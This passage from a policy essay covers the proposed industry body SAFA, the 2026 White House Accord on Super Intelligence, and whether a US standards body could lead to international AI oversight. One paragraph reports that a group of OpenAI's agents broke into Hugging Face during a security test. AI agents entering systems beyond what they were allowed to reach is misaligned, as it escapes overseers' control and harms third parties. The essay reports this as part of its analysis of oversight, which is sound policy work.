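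By 24 September the companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

SAFA would have four main tasks, as 李 describes them:

- support testing by outsiders before a company deploys a model;
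- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- decide who is qualified to audit a laboratory or its models.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up. They would like to add to CAISI's tests, but nobody has worked out how the two organisations would divide the work.

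Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies also have not explained how SAFA would enforce its rules. FINRA can end a broker's career because brokers have to belong to it and the SEC supports its decisions. A voluntary association can criticise or expel a company, but the company can keep selling its models. SAFA might gain some power if insurers or large customers began to require its approval, though that could take years.

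A slowdown without government oversight would also be legally risky. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and supervision by a federal agency is one of the main protections for an industry body that limits what its members do. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, they could be sued even if their reasons were good.

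The companies seem to want leaders whom both parties in Washington would take seriously. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), they have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan is a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026. 李 lists other people under discussion for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The companies had not contacted everyone on the list.

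Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano's two roles show how hard it would be to find experts with no ties to the companies or to the government's own testers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together on industry standards before, through the Frontier Model Forum, which they set up with Microsoft in July 2023, three months before Hassabis proposed the three institutions. SAFA is meant to do more than the Forum to put standards into practice, and it might also test models itself. This suggests that the companies no longer think the Forum is enough. One person who had worked on the Forum doubted that another such organisation would solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes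 respond to worries about risk by creating a new body.

By 6 December 2026 there was no public sign that SAFA had opened. Hassabis's year-end target for a federally supervised body also looked unachievable, because the White House had chosen a different approach.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports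 that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work with a 120-day deadline and told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair, the intelligence director Jay Clayton, once ran the SEC, so he has experience of supervising a self-regulatory organisation, FINRA. But the SEC can reject FINRA's rules, and the accord gives the task force no comparable power.

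The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed on dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

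The accord does address one danger that Hassabis's body might miss, which is an accident while a company is still testing a model. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a security test. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an accident. The White House wants the new controls to stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An internal team that watches models throughout their development is more likely to prevent that than an examiner who sees only the finished product.

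The auditors are a weaker substitute for Hassabis's examiners. Each company will hire its own, and the accord sets no common test for them to apply. SAFA could eventually decide which auditors are qualified, but the companies have to hire theirs by 31 December and SAFA may not open until 2027. A company could pick a lenient auditor in the meantime, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

Meta and Nvidia signed the accord even though their chief executives had opposed the federal body. So the accord covers more of the industry than SAFA would, but the companies arrange the checks themselves.

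### Why it could be a first step

American rules could spread abroad because developers want American customers. A company that must pass a test to sell in the United States will build its model to pass, and selling that model everywhere is usually cheaper than maintaining a less safe version for other countries. Other governments could accept the American results or adopt the tests themselves. European data-protection law spread in a similar way after it took effect in 2018. Some multinational companies extended its protections to customers elsewhere, and countries such as Brazil passed laws like it.

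The body's tests could also help a future international inspectorate. Governments have not agreed what an AI inspector should measure. An organisation with money, computing power and access to unreleased models would be well placed to work this out, and other countries could see whether its methods worked before making any agreement.

There is also a political reason to start with a US body. The US government had objected even to the UN's scientific panel, and it did not sign the September 2026 call by a group of world leaders for an international institution. It was very unlikely to begin with an AI version of the IAEA. A US body could at least cover Google, OpenAI and Anthropic while diplomats waited for a better time to negotiate an international one.

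OpenAI treats national and international rules as compatible. Altman called for both at the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day after the leaders published their statement, and said that OpenAI would slow down. According to Stan, OpenAI has also asked the United States to lead work on global standards for self-improving AI systems. Hassabis also seems to see the American body as a beginning, since in Dublin that October he was still asking for an international one.

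But the essay contains no plan for moving from an American body to an international one. Hassabis writes only that the American effort would be a "strong starting point" and would ideally spur other countries to reach a consensus. He doesn't offer their governments seats on the board, propose a date for talks or say when the United States should give up sole control. Google's plan, under which other countries would accept American approvals, wouldn't give them a say in the standards either.

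The argument about market access also depends on passing being compulsory. Foreign developers have to take an American test seriously only if failing it keeps them out of the US market. Neither SAFA, as its founders have described it, nor the accord can keep them out. For now, other governments could copy only voluntary testing, which Britain's AI Security Institute already does.

### Why critics could call it a substitute

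Industry funding is an obvious worry. The Next Web asks whether a body funded by the laboratories could tell them to stop when it is looking for deception in the models they profit from. Hassabis's answer is federal oversight and a board with a majority of independent directors. FINRA shows that regulated companies can pay for their own regulator.

FINRA, however, has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. If three companies shared SAFA's costs equally and one left, SAFA would lose a third of its budget. A law making membership and fees compulsory would largely solve this problem. Hassabis's body might eventually have had such a law, but SAFA's founders plan to start without one.

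Other critics object to self-regulation itself. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it, as Stan reports. Supporters can reply that government testers lack money and staff, which is partly why some members of SAFA's working group want to add to CAISI's tests. But companies could also pay fees to a government agency and leave it in charge. Amodei preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

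Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks the rules would favour the companies writing them. On 13 September he accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, according to The Straits Times, and says the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Hassabis's plan addresses part of this complaint. It exempts models below the frontier, lets any organisation qualify as a Frontier Lab and gives open-source developers a voice on the board. 李 says that under SAFA, Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The early burden would thus fall mostly on the founders themselves, which would be unusual for a cartel.

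Still, smaller companies would face the rules as soon as their models caught up. By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have chosen the thresholds and designed the tests around their own ways of working. Gomez's objection applies more strongly to SAFA than to the July plan, in which independent directors and a federal agency could have overruled the companies.

Foreign governments have their own reasons to be cautious about an American standards body. In June the United States used export law to freeze a company's models without warning. A country that relied on the body would have to trust Washington not to use it for commercial or diplomatic advantage, for example by approving a model for American customers and delaying it for everyone else. European officials heard about Hassabis's plan before he published it, but the plan would give them no vote.

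So far, though, SAFA and the accord have substituted for a federal regulator more than for any international institution. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so its signatories can still expect Congress to act. They and their allies disagree about how much more the country needs. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If Sacks's view prevails, the step Hassabis proposed will not have happened, because the United States will have no supervised standards body for other countries to recognise or join.

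China is the hardest case for any version of the plan, because companies that do not need American customers can ignore the test. The Chinese government would have no role in writing the standards and might see them as a way to protect American companies.

Open weights make this worse, although Hassabis writes that the framework could cover open models too. The US government could stop American cloud companies from hosting a Chinese model that had failed the test, but it could do little about people who downloaded the weights and ran them on their own machines. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check Chinese models before their developers released them, which would require Beijing's consent.
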